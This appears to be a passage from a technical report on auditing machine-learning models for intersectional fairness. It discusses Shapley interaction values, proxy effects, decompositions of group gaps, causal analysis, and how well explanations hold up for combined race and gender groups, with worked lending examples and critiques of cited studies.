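Xiong and Gao (2026, *Technical Report*) applied a related method, causal ANOVA, to the COMPAS data. They studied whether defendants were recorded as reoffending within two years, not the COMPAS score. They assume that race, sex and age affect a defendant's prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, and that all five affect reoffending. In a simulation based on these assumptions, they redraw selected attributes and measure how much the outcomes change, as a share of the outcomes' variance.

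The score was 0.034 for sex, 0.050 for race and 0.072 for the two together. Each separate score is a full effect that already includes the interaction, so adding them counts it twice. The sum exceeds the joint score by 0.011, which is the size of the interaction. The interaction was largest among defendants under 25, at 0.023. The joint score is smaller than the sum of the separate scores, contrary to Xiong and Gao's conclusion that sex and race jointly contribute more than their separate scores imply.

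The interaction score also does not show that the effects on the *probability* of reoffending are non-additive. The method simulates a yes/no outcome for each defendant, which can create an interaction by itself. For example, a simulation of the additive lending model could draw a random number for each applicant and approve those whose probability is at least that high. If the number is 0.4, being a man or being white is enough for approval, and being both adds nothing. The scores would be 0.2 for each attribute, 0.3 for both and 0.1 for their interaction, even though the effects on the model's probabilities add up exactly.

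A logistic regression that Xiong and Gao fitted to the real data gives better evidence of an interaction. Among defendants aged 25 to 45, being a woman lowered the log-odds of reoffending by 0.61 for Black defendants but by only 0.04 for white defendants.

### Marginal or conditional averages

To calculate *v*(gender), the software replaces the applicant's race with other people's values. It can draw them from the whole population, which gives a *marginal* average, or only from people of the same gender, which gives a *conditional* average. The two averages are equal if race and gender are independent, but if race and gender are correlated, the choice can change both the attributions and the interaction.

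Lender B approved 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, regardless of gender, but three-quarters of its female applicants were Black. The table shows how feature attributions explain the lender's prediction for a Black woman, which is 10 points below the average.

| Average used | Gender (Shapley) | Race (Shapley) | Interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | −10 points | 0 |
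| Conditional | −2.5 points | −7.5 points | +5 points |

The marginal version correctly shows that the model uses only race. The conditional version attributes some of the effect to gender, because knowing that an applicant is a woman makes it more likely that she is Black. It also reports an interaction that the model does not contain. Fumagalli and colleagues found a more extreme case in a simulation with four features whose pairwise correlations were all 0.9. One feature had no role in the true formula, but its conditional pure effect was as large as those of the others.

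Marginal averages, by contrast, can combine one person's age with another's work history and produce an impossible applicant, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of experience. The training data may contain no such case, so the model's prediction for it may mean little.

Marginal averages are the better default for checking whether a model itself combines race and gender, because they cannot give credit to an attribute that the model does not use. Conditional averages suit an auditor who wants to know what an attribute reveals about a person's likely prediction, including through proxies.

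### Grouping the features that interact

Few people could read a complete explanation, which has a number for every set of features. In *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024) report that nSHAP, a method that scores every set, produced 751 non-zero values for one prediction from a ten-feature model of bike rentals. For a model that predicts Covid-19 survival, it took 30 minutes to produce 2,516 values for one patient.

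Ordinary SHAP took less than a second for the same patient, but its explanation was misleading. It attributed a 7.1-point increase in his predicted chance of survival to his high blood pressure, a known risk factor. The patient was 55, younger than most in the data, and the model predicted less harm from high blood pressure and diabetes at that age. SHAP assigned part of the benefit of this interaction to high blood pressure.

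Xu and colleagues' method, iSHAP, sorts the features into groups that interact and gives each group one number:

1. For each pair of features, it calculates the interaction with many random sets of the other features and uses a *t*-test to check whether the average differs from zero.
2. It links the pairs that pass the test. Only features connected by a chain of links can share a group.
3. It looks for the grouping that best reproduces the prediction when the groups' separate effects are added up. Each pair of features inside a group incurs a penalty, so large groups have to earn their place.
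4. It calculates Shapley values with the groups as the players, and reports how much of each group's effect comes from interaction.

For the white man in the product model, treating gender and race separately predicts the average, but the model's actual output differs from the average by 0.2. The squared error is 0.04, so iSHAP would group the two features if the penalty were below 0.04. In the additive model, separate effects reproduce the prediction exactly, so iSHAP would keep the features separate. For the Covid-19 patient, iSHAP put age, high blood pressure and diabetes in one group.

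The groups also predicted model behaviour better. Xu and colleagues mixed the features of two people and used both explanations to estimate the model's prediction for the mixture. On a credit dataset, iSHAP's estimates accounted for about 90% of the variation in the model's predictions, compared with 60% to 70% for SHAP, LIME and nSHAP. A faster version of iSHAP can handle hundreds of features but does not guarantee the best grouping.

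iSHAP puts each feature in only one group, so if race interacts with gender and, separately, with age, it has to merge all three or leave out one of the interactions. The grouping can also differ from person to person, and Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) warn in *Dimensions of Power* that scores calculated under different groupings are not comparable. An auditor could not simply average iSHAP scores over all Black women if race and gender shared a group for some of them and not for others.

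Naudot and colleagues also note that a group can score high because its members interact or because each is important alone. The group {gender, race} scores 0.2 for the white man in both the product model and the additive model. Auditors who use grouped scores therefore need the separate interaction figure that iSHAP provides.

### Labelling how a feature acts

Even a correct interaction value can leave out what an auditor most needs to know. Suppose one lender sends applicants for extra checks if they are Black or female, and another does so only if they are both. A Black woman is checked at the first lender, where either attribute alone would be enough. A Black man avoids the checks at the second because he is not a woman. If all four race and gender groups are the same size, the interaction value for race and gender is −0.25 for both applicants.

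Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, uses an abstract version of this example to argue for adding a label to each feature. The method compares the person with a sample of other people. For each feature, it measures the *standalone effect*, which is the change when another person takes on this one value, and the *in-context effect*, which is the change when this person loses it. The difference between the two is the interaction with all other features combined. These are versions of the pure and full effects described above. The method also measures what the remaining features do without this one, and then assigns one of six labels:

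- *Inactive*: the feature has no effect worth reporting.
- *Standalone*: the effect is about the same alone and in context.
- *Amplified*: the other features strengthen the effect.
- *Redundant*: the other features weaken the effect because they already produce much of it themselves.
- *Gated*: the other features weaken the effect or switch it off without replacing it.
- *Reversed*: the other features change the effect's direction.

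Gender and race are both "amplified" for everyone in the product model and "standalone" for everyone in the additive model. Being Black is "redundant" for the Black woman at the first lender and "gated" for the Black man at the second. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, because removing race from the first lender's rule would not spare the Black woman the checks. Patel and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an applicant with a low income and high debts would not get the loan approved by changing only one of the two.

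Oh tested the labels on models trained on artificial data with known rules. The method correctly identified 74% of redundant cases and 76% of gated ones, while the sign and size of interaction values could not separate the two at all. But the same labelling rules did about as well when Oh applied them to k-SII values. The labels are therefore the useful part, and auditors could add them to existing tools.

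Oh's method was slightly worse than k-SII at finding which pairs interact. Between 86% and 91% of its top-ranked pairs did interact, compared with 94% to 95% for k-SII. For Friedman's H-statistic, an older measure based on partial dependence, the figure was 54% on one type of tree model and 15% on a neural network.

On real data, Oh looked for pairs of attributions with the same sign and SHAP values within 10% of each other. In four datasets, 45% to 57% of these pairs had different labels. For example, two wines had SHAP values of 0.170 and 0.175 for alcohol, but alcohol acted alone in one prediction and was amplified in the other. Similar attributions for features that act differently are therefore common in trained models, though Oh did not test whether the labels help people understand them.

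Oh also reports that interactions made up 42% to 79% of the explained effect across six datasets and six types of model. These figures probably overstate the importance of interactions, because Oh takes absolute values of the interactions before averaging over the comparison people but averages the standalone effects first, which lets their positive and negative values cancel. Each result is also based on only ten people per dataset and model.

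One of the six datasets, Adult, is a standard set of US census records, including race and sex, used to predict high incomes. In Adult, interactions made up 58% to 69% of the explained effect but were active in only about 10% of person-feature pairs, compared with 78% to 90% in the data on Californian house prices. Much of this difference may come from the data format. Adult has 81 columns because each category, such as an occupation, has its own yes/no column, and most of these columns are irrelevant to any one person. We also can't tell from an average over all 81 columns whether race and sex interact.

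## Explaining group gaps when sensitive attributes act through other features

When a model's inputs leave out race and gender, feature attributions include no value for either. The model can still produce gaps between groups, or an interaction, through *proxies*, which are features that carry information about a sensitive attribute. Besides postcodes, *On Explaining Unfairness* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2024) gives personality tests as proxies for disability and résumé keywords as proxies for gender.

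### A zero attribution does not prove equal treatment

One test for proxies is to include the sensitive attribute in the explanation and check that its Shapley value is zero for everyone. Ferrara (2026) shows that this test works for a linear model with independent features but can fail when features are related. The result appears in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a doctoral thesis that reprints a paper written with Carlos Mougan and others.

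In the counterexample, an ordinary feature *X*<sub>1</sub> is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2. The protected feature *Z* is the square of *X*<sub>1</sub>, so it is either 1 or 4. The model uses only *X*<sub>1</sub>. Suppose its score is 50 + 10 × *X*<sub>1</sub>, and a lender approves everyone who scores at least 65.

| Group | Possible scores | Average score | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Z* = 1 | 40 or 60 | 50 | 0% |
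| *Z* = 4 | 30 or 70 | 50 | 50% |

The lender approves half of one group and nobody in the other, but the Shapley value of *Z* is zero with both marginal and conditional averages. It is zero with marginal averages because the model doesn't use *Z*, and with conditional averages because knowing *Z* leaves the expected score at 50.

The result changes if the auditor explains the approval decision instead of the score. The conditional Shapley value of *Z* is then −12.5 percentage points in the first group and +12.5 in the second, though the marginal value is still zero. Auditors should therefore explain both the score and the decision that affects people.

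Ferrara defines *equal treatment* more strictly, requiring the whole set of attributions to have the same distribution in every group. This guarantees demographic parity, because each person's attributions add up to their prediction minus the average. Demographic parity doesn't guarantee equal treatment, however. Suppose a model adds two features, and the first raises one group's scores by 2 points on average while the second lowers them by 2. If the pattern is reversed in the other group, both groups can have identical scores even though their attributions differ.

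Checking each feature's attributions separately can also miss differences between groups' scores. Suppose two features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the score is the first minus the second. One group contains the people whose two features match, and the other contains everyone else. Each feature's attributions have the same distribution in both groups, but everyone in the first group scores 0 and everyone in the second scores 1 or −1.

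The paper trains a second classifier, the Equal Treatment Inspector, to predict a person's group from all their attributions together. If it does better than chance on people outside its training data, the model treats the groups differently. In US census data on income, the inspector found differences between racial groups that a comparison of predictions missed, and education was a major source of them. In a simulation where the model ignored a feature correlated with the group, the inspector correctly found no difference, while a classifier trained on the input features wrongly indicated one.

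The inspector in these experiments was a logistic regression, which would miss both of the small examples above. In the first, the attributions for *X*<sub>1</sub> are ±10 in one group and ±20 in the other, so no weighting of them ranks one group above the other. An inspector made of decision trees could tell the groups apart. An auditor could also train an inspector to recognise combined groups, but its success would show only that the model treats those groups differently, not that race and gender interact.

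### Dividing a gap among features

Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, explain the gap between groups directly. They give each person's prediction a positive or negative sign according to group, adjust for group size, and apply the Shapley formula. The resulting values add up to the demographic parity gap, measured as the difference in average predictions:

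Sum of feature values = average prediction in group 0 − average prediction in group 1

A feature's share of the gap is its average attribution in one group minus its average attribution in the other. An auditor who already has SHAP values for everyone can calculate it by subtraction.

Begley and colleagues tested this on a model that predicts high incomes from the Adult census data. The model's gap between men and women was 0.193. When they retrained it with a penalty for using sex, the attribution for sex fell to zero, but the gap fell only to 0.184, and the two models agreed on more than 98% of test cases. The attributions rose for marital status and for relationship, a feature whose values include "husband" and "wife". Engineers can therefore reduce one feature's attribution by making the model rely on proxies, but they can't reduce the total across features without reducing the gap.

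A model can satisfy demographic parity without equal treatment, because large feature contributions to the group gap can sum to zero. When Begley and colleagues corrected the original model to satisfy demographic parity, marital status and other features still favoured one sex, and the contributions of sex and relationship almost exactly offset them.

*Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) divides a gap in two stages. It uses the same census data but measures the true positive rate, the share of high earners the model identifies. The first stage treats men and women as the "players" in the Shapley formula and divides credit for the overall rate between them. The second stage divides each group's credit among the features.

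The first stage gave men 1.047 and women 0.565, a difference of 0.482. These figures are the rates at which the model identified high earners, divided by 0.5, the rate for random guessing. The model therefore identified high-earning men 24 percentage points more often than high-earning women. With two groups, the difference between their Shapley values always equals the ordinary gap, so this stage adds no information about the gap's size. The second stage explains the gap. The table also shows the Equal Surplus result, from a faster method that scores each feature alone and divides the remainder equally.

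| Contribution to the gap in men's favour | Shapley | Equal Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Age | +0.430 | +0.817 |
| Hours worked | +0.281 | +0.218 |
| Education | +0.067 | −0.152 |
| Marital status | −0.296 | −0.402 |
| Total | 0.482 | 0.481 |

The two methods give different sizes for age's effect and opposite directions for education's, although neither education figure is significantly different from zero. In both, marital status narrows the gap, whereas Begley and colleagues found that it was a major contributor to the gap in their study. The two studies used different fairness measures, features and ways of handling missing features, so an auditor can't conclude from one decomposition that marital status generally helps or harms women.

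Amri-Jouidel and colleagues also extend their method to combined groups by dividing the credit by gender, then by ethnicity, then by feature. They prove a theorem about this extension but do not test it. Their experiments cover only gender, although the census data include ethnicity.

The proof does show how an auditor could recover an interaction. Among men, the difference between the two ethnic groups' Shapley values is half the overall ethnic gap plus half the interaction contrast, and among women it is half the gap minus half the contrast. Subtracting the women's difference from the men's therefore gives the contrast. For Lender A, which has no overall racial gap, the differences are +20 points for men and −20 points for women, which gives the correct contrast of 40 points.

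### Dividing an interaction among features

The sum rule also leads to a simpler joint version. This version is derived here, not taken from a published method, so no experiment shows how well it works in practice.

Suppose an auditor calculates everyone's attributions from the same baseline *b*. Let φ<sub>*i*</sub>(*g*) be the average attribution of feature *i* in group *g*, and let *P*(*g*) be the group's average prediction. For each group,

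Σ<sub>*i*</sub> φ<sub>*i*</sub>(*g*) = *P*(*g*) − *b*

Now add the equations for Black women and white men, and subtract those for white women and Black men. The baseline appears twice with each sign, so it cancels:

Σ<sub>*i*</sub> [φ<sub>*i*</sub>(Black women) − φ<sub>*i*</sub>(white women) − φ<sub>*i*</sub>(Black men) + φ<sub>*i*</sub>(white men)] = *P*(Black women) − *P*(white women) − *P*(Black men) + *P*(white men)

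The right-hand side is the interaction contrast of the average predictions. The bracket on the left is each feature's contribution to it.

A hypothetical lender gives every applicant 80 points, then deducts 20 for living in certain postcodes and 10 for an income below a cutoff. Race and gender are not inputs to the score. The baseline is an applicant with neither deduction, so each feature's attribution is its deduction.

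| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live in those postcodes | 10% | 15% | 45% | 85% | +35 |
| Income below the cutoff | 10% | 40% | 30% | 90% | +30 |
| Average attribution, postcode | −2 | −3 | −9 | −17 | −7 |
| Average attribution, income | −1 | −4 | −3 | −9 | −3 |
| Average score | 77 | 73 | 68 | 54 | −10 |

Black women score 10 points below their additive prediction of 64. Postcode accounts for 7 of those points and income for 3.

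Postcode and income do not interact in this model, because the deduction for each does not depend on the other. The interaction between race and gender comes from where the applicants live and what they earn. An auditor who looked only for interactions inside the model would miss it, because an interaction index for postcode and income would be zero for every applicant.

If the lender dropped the postcode deduction and changed nothing else, the contrast would shrink to −3. If it retrained the model without postcodes, the new model could rely on other proxies instead, as happened when Begley and colleagues suppressed sex.

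The calculation depends on everyone having the same baseline. If software compared each group with its own average, the total attribution would average zero within every group, and the explanation would no longer show the interaction. Attributions calculated in log-odds add up to the interaction in log-odds, not in approval rates.

Contributions can also cancel. If postcode contributed −12 points and income +12, the total would be zero, so an auditor should report each feature's contribution as well as the total. Because the method compares averages, it can't detect differences in spread like those in the example with *X*<sub>1</sub> and its square.

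### Explanations that guarantee a decision

A logical explanation is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the decision whatever the person's other features are, so it involves no averaging. At the earlier lender that ordered extra checks on anyone Black or female, a Black woman's check has two explanations, her race alone and her gender alone. At the lender that checked only people who were both, her check has one explanation, which contains both attributes.

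In *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, Cooper and Bousdira (2026) call an explanation fair if it contains no protected feature. They also discard an explanation if another covers all the same people and more. They show that the result can depend on which combinations of features are possible.

In one example, gender is the protected attribute, and a rule approves men with no spouse and anyone with exactly one. For a married man, "one spouse" is enough to guarantee approval, but "man" isn't, because the rule would refuse a man with two spouses. If the law allows at most one spouse, no such man exists, so "man" also guarantees approval and an unfair explanation appears alongside the fair one. The unfair explanation correctly reflects that the rule approves every man but refuses unmarried women.

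A constraint between features can also leave only an unfair explanation. Suppose an adoption agency records whether a child is the same race as each of two prospective parents, and whether the parents are the same race as each other. Only the last feature is protected. The agency approves if the child matches both parents, or if the child matches neither but the parents match each other. If the child matches both parents, the parents must match each other, and the rule approves exactly those couples who are the same race. The protected feature is then the only explanation for an approval, even when the child matches both parents, which would seem a fair explanation without the constraint.

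Ignoring constraints can also make a fair rule look unfair. Suppose a company pays a bonus to employees who met their goals and are either female or not pregnant. If only women can be pregnant, this rule pays everyone who met their goals. An audit that ignores this constraint could wrongly explain some bonuses by gender.

Constraints also affect audits that change one attribute at a time. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part I)* (2025) states that a system can treat people the same when they differ in either of two attributes, but not when they differ in both. This can happen when the combinations in between don't exist. If the auditor could test them, changing both attributes would be the same as changing one and then the other, so the treatment would stay the same. Suppose a database has one column for "male" and another for "female", and a model approves only men. Changing either column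 alone produces an impossible record, so an auditor who discards impossible records would find the problem only by changing both columns together.

Logical explanations can catch cases that this kind of test misses. In another of Cooper and Bousdira's examples, a protected attribute is true whenever exactly one of two ordinary features is true, and the model's decision copies the protected attribute. No two people differ only in that attribute, so a test that compares such pairs finds nothing. But the protected attribute is the only logical explanation for each decision, because it covers more people than the two ordinary features do.

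These explanations take a lot of computation. For many types of model, a standard logic solver can check in one run whether any two possible people who differ only in protected features get different decisions. Checking that every decision has a fair explanation can be much harder, and Cooper and Bousdira say this makes their definitions difficult to apply. If no constraints link protected features to the others, the two checks are equivalent.

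The method also covers only strict rules, not correlations. People of every race live in most postcodes, so "lives in this postcode" would count as a fair explanation even if the lender used nothing else and its approval rates differed greatly by race. Cooper and Bousdira discuss protecting every feature that a protected feature influences. To do that, an auditor needs a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects.

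### Causal paths from several attributes

A causal analysis separates the ways in which a gap between groups can arise. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) uses the example of a score that predicts reoffending:

- The *direct effect* is the change in the score if race changes but the person's prior record doesn't.
- The *indirect effect* is the change that comes from race affecting the prior record.
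- The *spurious effect* comes from something associated with both race and the score, such as birthplace.

*Causal intersectionality for fair ranking* (2020) applies causal analysis to gender and race together. The auditor supplies a structural causal model (a causal graph and a formula for how each variable depends on its causes). The auditor then decides which mediators (features on the path from a sensitive attribute to the outcome) are legitimate reasons for a difference between groups. A mediator can be legitimate for one attribute but not the other.

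The example of the lender that deducts points for postcode and income shows why this choice matters. Suppose race and gender cause all the differences in postcode and income between the four groups, and the auditor considers effects through postcode illegitimate for both attributes. Black women actually score 54 on average, and the table shows what their average would be without the illegitimate effects.

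| Income is a legitimate reason for | Postcode deduction | Income deduction | Score | Unjustified shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither gap | −2 | −1 | 77 | 23 |
| The gender gap only | −2 | −4 | 74 | 20 |
| The racial gap only | −2 | −3 | 75 | 21 |
| Both gaps | −2 | −9 | 69 | 15 |

In the second row, for example, the auditor keeps the effect of gender on income but removes the effect of race, so the income deduction is the one for white women. Accepting income for gender alone excuses 3 points of the shortfall, and for race alone 2 points. Accepting it for both excuses 8 points, because this also excuses the 3-point interaction in income. The joint contrast of attributions can measure that interaction, but the auditor still has to judge whether it is legitimate.

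*Causal Multi-Level Fairness* (2020) allows some sensitive attributes to describe people's surroundings instead of the people themselves. An auditor could then treat a neighbourhood's poverty as a sensitive attribute, not just as a proxy for race.

These explanations depend on the causal model being right. *Practical Guide for Causal Pathways and Sub-group Disparity Analysis* (2024) must assume, among other things, that no unmeasured factor influences both the sensitive attribute and the outcome. If birthplace affected both postcode and income, for instance, an auditor who left it out could attribute its effects to race.

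*Estimation and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Decomposition in Health Disparity Research* (2020) estimates how much of a disparity between intersectional groups would disappear, and how much would remain, if the groups no longer differed in a mediator. It notes that unmeasured factors are likely to be correlated with group membership in many situations, and includes a sensitivity analysis of how much they could change the result. It adds that a mediator may not mean the same thing in every group. For example, White men who report discrimination may be describing a loss of privilege, while Black women may be describing several forms of discrimination at once. Treating their answers as equivalent could give the wrong size for the indirect effect even if the causal graph is correct.

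## Whether explanations are equally reliable for combined groups

An auditor who uses attributions to explain a gap assumes that they are equally accurate for every group. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) gives a hypothetical example in which they aren't. A diagnostic model relies on irrelevant facts, such as which hospital a patient attends. Its explanations show this for men, but for women they wrongly indicate that the model relies on fever and heart rate. Doctors would learn to distrust the model's diagnoses for men but would keep trusting them for women.

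### Fidelity and stability

*Fidelity* is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. One way to measure it is to use the explanation to make predictions and compare them with the model's. If LIME's linear formula gives the same decision as the original model for 90 of 100 applicants, its fidelity is 90%. Another way is to add a little noise to every feature except those the explanation ranks highest. If the prediction changes a lot, the explanation has missed something important.

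*Stability* is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. If an applicant's income rises by $10 and the main reason given for refusal switches from debts to postcode, the explanation is unstable.

Both measures compare the explanation with the model, without using the applicant's actual outcome. An explanation can therefore have high fidelity to a model that is often wrong.

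### Gaps between groups defined by one attribute

In 2022 two teams tested whether explanations are equally good for different groups. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each of four datasets. The table shows, in percentage points, how far LIME's fidelity for the worst-served group fell below its average.

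| Prediction | Groups | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | Men and women | 0.8 | 6.9 |
| Passing the bar exam | Five racial groups | 2.0 | 21.4 |
| Death in intensive care | Men and women | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Reoffending | Two racial groups | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The 21.4-point figure is the most extreme result, and most of the gaps are small. The worst-served group was not always the minority.

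SHAP had no fidelity gaps when it used every feature, because its attributions always add up to the model's prediction. This doesn't show that the explanations are informative, since the attributions add up even when SHAP splits a joint effect between race and gender. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues limited the explanations to fewer features, as people often do to make them readable.

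They also tried to remove the gaps. With a neural network, retraining LIME's formulas with extra weight on the cases they got wrong helped on three datasets, but not on the reoffending data. Making the network itself fairer reduced the gap for one type of explanation from 7.4 points to 0.8 on the bar exam data. But the fairer network predicted that over 99% of students would pass, and predictions are easy to explain when almost all of them are the same.

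Dai and colleagues compared six explanation methods on three datasets, using one sensitive attribute in each. They found a statistically significant difference between groups in 30 of 162 comparisons. Fidelity, measured by adding noise to the less important features, differed in 11 of 36 comparisons, and stability differed in 5 of 36. Most of these differences involved neural networks.

Chance would produce about eight significant results in 162 tests, so finding 30 suggests that some of the differences are real. But the individual results are weak, because each test compared only five averages per group, from five random splits of the same data. The smallest *p*-value such a test can give is 0.008, which would not be significant after correcting for 162 tests.

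The two studies measured different things, so SHAP could have no gaps in the first but the most frequent fidelity gaps in the second. SHAP's values can add up to the model's prediction for everyone while its ranking of features is less accurate for one group.

### Where the gaps come from

In *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024) looked for causes by simulating 20,000 people with one binary sensitive attribute and two other features. They changed one condition at a time and measured the difference in LIME's fidelity between the two groups. The table shows the largest gap they found under each condition, always with a neural network.

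| Condition | Largest gap, in points |
|---|---|
| One group makes up a small share of the training data | 1.6 |
| A feature that affects the outcome is missing | 1.6 |
| The training data cover only part of one group's range | 4.5 |
| The attribute changes how another feature relates to the outcome | 27.6 |

The last condition is an interaction between the sensitive attribute and an ordinary feature, as when higher income predicts repayment for men but not for women. The gap was 27.6 points when the network did not receive the sensitive attribute and 5.9 points when it did. The other two features largely reveal a person's group in this simulation, so the network could probably learn a separate rule for each group without the attribute. LIME's linear formula would fit such a model poorly where the model switches from one rule to the other.

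The results on real data were less clear. In census data on income, the fidelity gap between men and women was 7.8 points when the network received gender and 6.7 when it didn't, the reverse of the pattern in the simulation. Deleting a sensitive attribute can therefore narrow or widen the fidelity gap between groups, so an auditor has to measure the effect.

Mhasawade and colleagues did not simulate two sensitive attributes, but their main result suggests that explanations may be poor for a combined group when a feature predicts the outcome differently for that group. For example, if income predicts repayment differently only for Black women, a simple explanation fitted to everyone may describe the model well for most people but badly for Black women.

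### Why equal quality by race and by gender is not enough

Auditing explanations one attribute at a time has the same weakness as auditing predictions that way. Additive explanations make the problem worse for small groups, as this report's own example shows.

Suppose a model gives each applicant their group's approval rate from the lender example in the opening section, but the groups now have unequal sizes. An auditor explains the model by using least squares to fit a formula with one effect for gender and one for race.

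| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 400 | 400 | 80 | 20 |
| Model's prediction | 80% | 70% | 60% | 30% |
| Explanation's prediction | 80.7% | 69.3% | 56.3% | 44.8% |
| Error, in points | +0.7 | −0.7 | −3.7 | +14.8 |

The explanation's average error is zero for men, women, white applicants and Black applicants, because least squares guarantees this for any attribute in the formula. But its estimate is almost 15 points too high for Black women.

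Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the gap between two groups in an explanation differs from the gap in the model by the difference between the groups' average errors. Here that difference is zero for race and for gender, so the explanation reproduces both marginal gaps exactly. However, Black women are 36 points behind white men in the explanation, compared with 50 points in the model.

An additive formula cannot represent the interaction, so it has an error for each group that is inversely proportional to the group's size. If the four groups were the same size, every error would be 5 points. With these sizes, the error for Black women is four times the error for Black men and twenty times the error for white women.

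Comparing the absolute size of the errors would reveal part of the problem. The average absolute error is 5.9 points for Black applicants and 0.7 for white applicants, but 1.4 for women and 1.2 for men. An auditor would conclude that the explanation is less accurate for Black applicants and about equally accurate for women and men.

Balagopalan and colleagues did not test combined groups because they were concerned about sample size. However, additive explanations are likely to be least accurate for the groups that are too small to test.

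### How MESD works

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *MESD*, propose a measure for combined groups, released in March 2026. The name stands for Multi-category Explanation Stability Disparity. The calculation has six steps:

1. *Combined groups.* The software puts each person in one group for their combination of sensitive attributes, such as race and gender.
2. *Averaged attributions.* It calculates SHAP and LIME attributions for each person, rescales both sets to the same total size, and takes a weighted average.
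3. *Perturbation.* It makes several altered copies of the person by adding random noise to the features and replacing some of them with a baseline value, such as the average. It then explains each copy.
4. *Stability score.* For each copy, it measures the distance *d* between the new attributions and the original ones and calculates 1/(1 + *d*). The person's score is the average over the copies. A score of 1 means that the explanation never changed, and a constant distance of 0.25 gives 0.8.
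5. *Separation by true label.* It averages the scores in each group separately for people with positive and negative outcomes, as equalized odds does. It applies shrinkage to each average, pulling it towards the average for everyone with that outcome. It then combines the two using the same weights for every group, so a group doesn't score lower just because more of its members reoffended.
6. *Tail weighting.* For each pair of groups, it calculates the gap between their scores and a risk, which is 1 minus the lower score. Only pairs whose risk exceeds a threshold count, and those furthest above it count most. MESD is the weighted average of their gaps.

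A score of zero is meant to show that explanations are equally stable for every group. The last step is based on Conditional Value-at-Risk, a financial measure of the average loss in the worst cases.

### What MESD found on three datasets

Popoola and Sheppard compared an ordinary neural network with several fairer alternatives. One was Reductions, an established method that trains a model under a limit on outcome gaps. Another was their own method, UEF, which trains many versions of the network and picks one that balances accuracy, demographic parity and MESD, where lower MESD scores are better.

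| Dataset | Attributes | Combined groups | Ordinary network | Reductions | UEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Age, sex | 4 | 0.0006 | 0.0015 | 0.0004 |
| Recidivism | Race, gender | 4 | 0.0156 | 0.0163 | 0.0034 |
| Adult | Age, race, sex | 8 | 0.0012 | 0.0043 | 0.0006 |

The paper gives the number of groups but not how many people were in each.

Stability scores run from 0 to 1, so the ordinary network's disparities on German Credit and Adult are about a tenth of a percentage point. Differences this small are unlikely to matter to readers of the explanations. The disparity on Recidivism is larger, but its standard deviation across five splits of the data is 0.0293, nearly twice the average. Because disparities can't be negative, a single split must account for at least three-quarters of the total.

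The results show that equalising outcomes does not necessarily make explanations equally stable. On the Adult dataset, Reductions cut the largest gap in approval rates between combined groups from 30.5 to 6.4 percentage points, but MESD more than tripled.

UEF had the lowest MESD on all three datasets, but the comparison is biased in its favour. According to the published algorithm, UEF selects among its candidate models using their scores on the test data, so its reported scores are partly due to chance.

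The scores also depend on the noise level and the explanation method. On the Adult dataset, MESD rose from about 0.001 to 0.006 as the researchers increased the noise in the altered copies, and SHAP alone gave higher values than LIME alone. Auditors can therefore compare two models' scores only if they use the same settings for both.

### Problems with the measure

For the ordinary network on Recidivism, Popoola and Sheppard also report the stability of each group. The scores for the two genders were 0.73 and 0.85 in one racial group and both 0.88 in the other. The groups therefore differ by up to 0.15, far more than one would expect from the MESD of 0.0156.

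The tail weighting may be part of the reason. The group that scores 0.73 belongs to three of the six pairs, and all three have a risk of 0.27 because risk depends only on the lower score. A threshold set to pick out the riskiest 10% of pairs is also 0.27, so no pair exceeds it and MESD is zero however unstable the worst group's explanations are. With a much lower threshold, the formula gives between 0.13 and 0.14 for these four scores. The published average matches neither value, and the group scores may come from a different run. An auditor should read the group scores directly.

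Without shrinkage, the smallest group on Recidivism had a stability of 0.65, compared with 0.72 to 0.75 for the others. Popoola and Sheppard first attribute this gap to the small sample, which would make shrinkage the right remedy, but later cite it as a disparity that outcome measures cannot detect. Without a margin of error, readers can't tell which description is right.

The shrinkage follows the same formula as in the earlier MAIHDA example, except that the auditor chooses the constant instead of estimating it from the data. A large constant can make a small group look ordinary even if it is the worst served, which is the group the measure is designed to find.

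Stability also doesn't show whether an explanation is correct. A method that gave every applicant the explanation "income, 100%" would be perfectly stable for every group but reveal nothing about the model. If a group's members are often close to a point where the model switches from one rule to another, small changes in their features change the actual reasons for the prediction, so an unstable explanation may be correct. Dai and colleagues note that a gap in stability between groups can come from the model or from the explanation method.

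MESD might not detect the problem in the example Popoola and Sheppard use to motivate it. A model approves a white man because of his income and credit history, and a Black woman with nearly the same finances because of her postcode and debt ratio. MESD compares only how stable the explanations are, so if both are equally stable, it is zero even though the reasons differ.

Finally, MESD compares groups with each other and has no additive prediction, so it cannot show whether race and gender interact, but the Recidivism scores can. Both groups in the second racial group score 0.88, so the additive prediction for the group at 0.73 is 0.85 and the interaction is −0.12. One gender has less stable explanations, but only in one racial group. A joint audit is meant to find this pattern, but here it may be noise because it depends on the group with the fewest people.

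### How much direct evidence exists

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a May 2026 survey of more than 300 publications, calls the fairness of explanations for combined groups "particularly underexplored". It describes MESD as the first measure of its kind, though the same two researchers wrote both the survey and the MESD paper. The survey suggests requiring explanations to be faithful for every group in a large collection, just as multicalibration requires predicted probabilities to be calibrated for every group, but doesn't test this.

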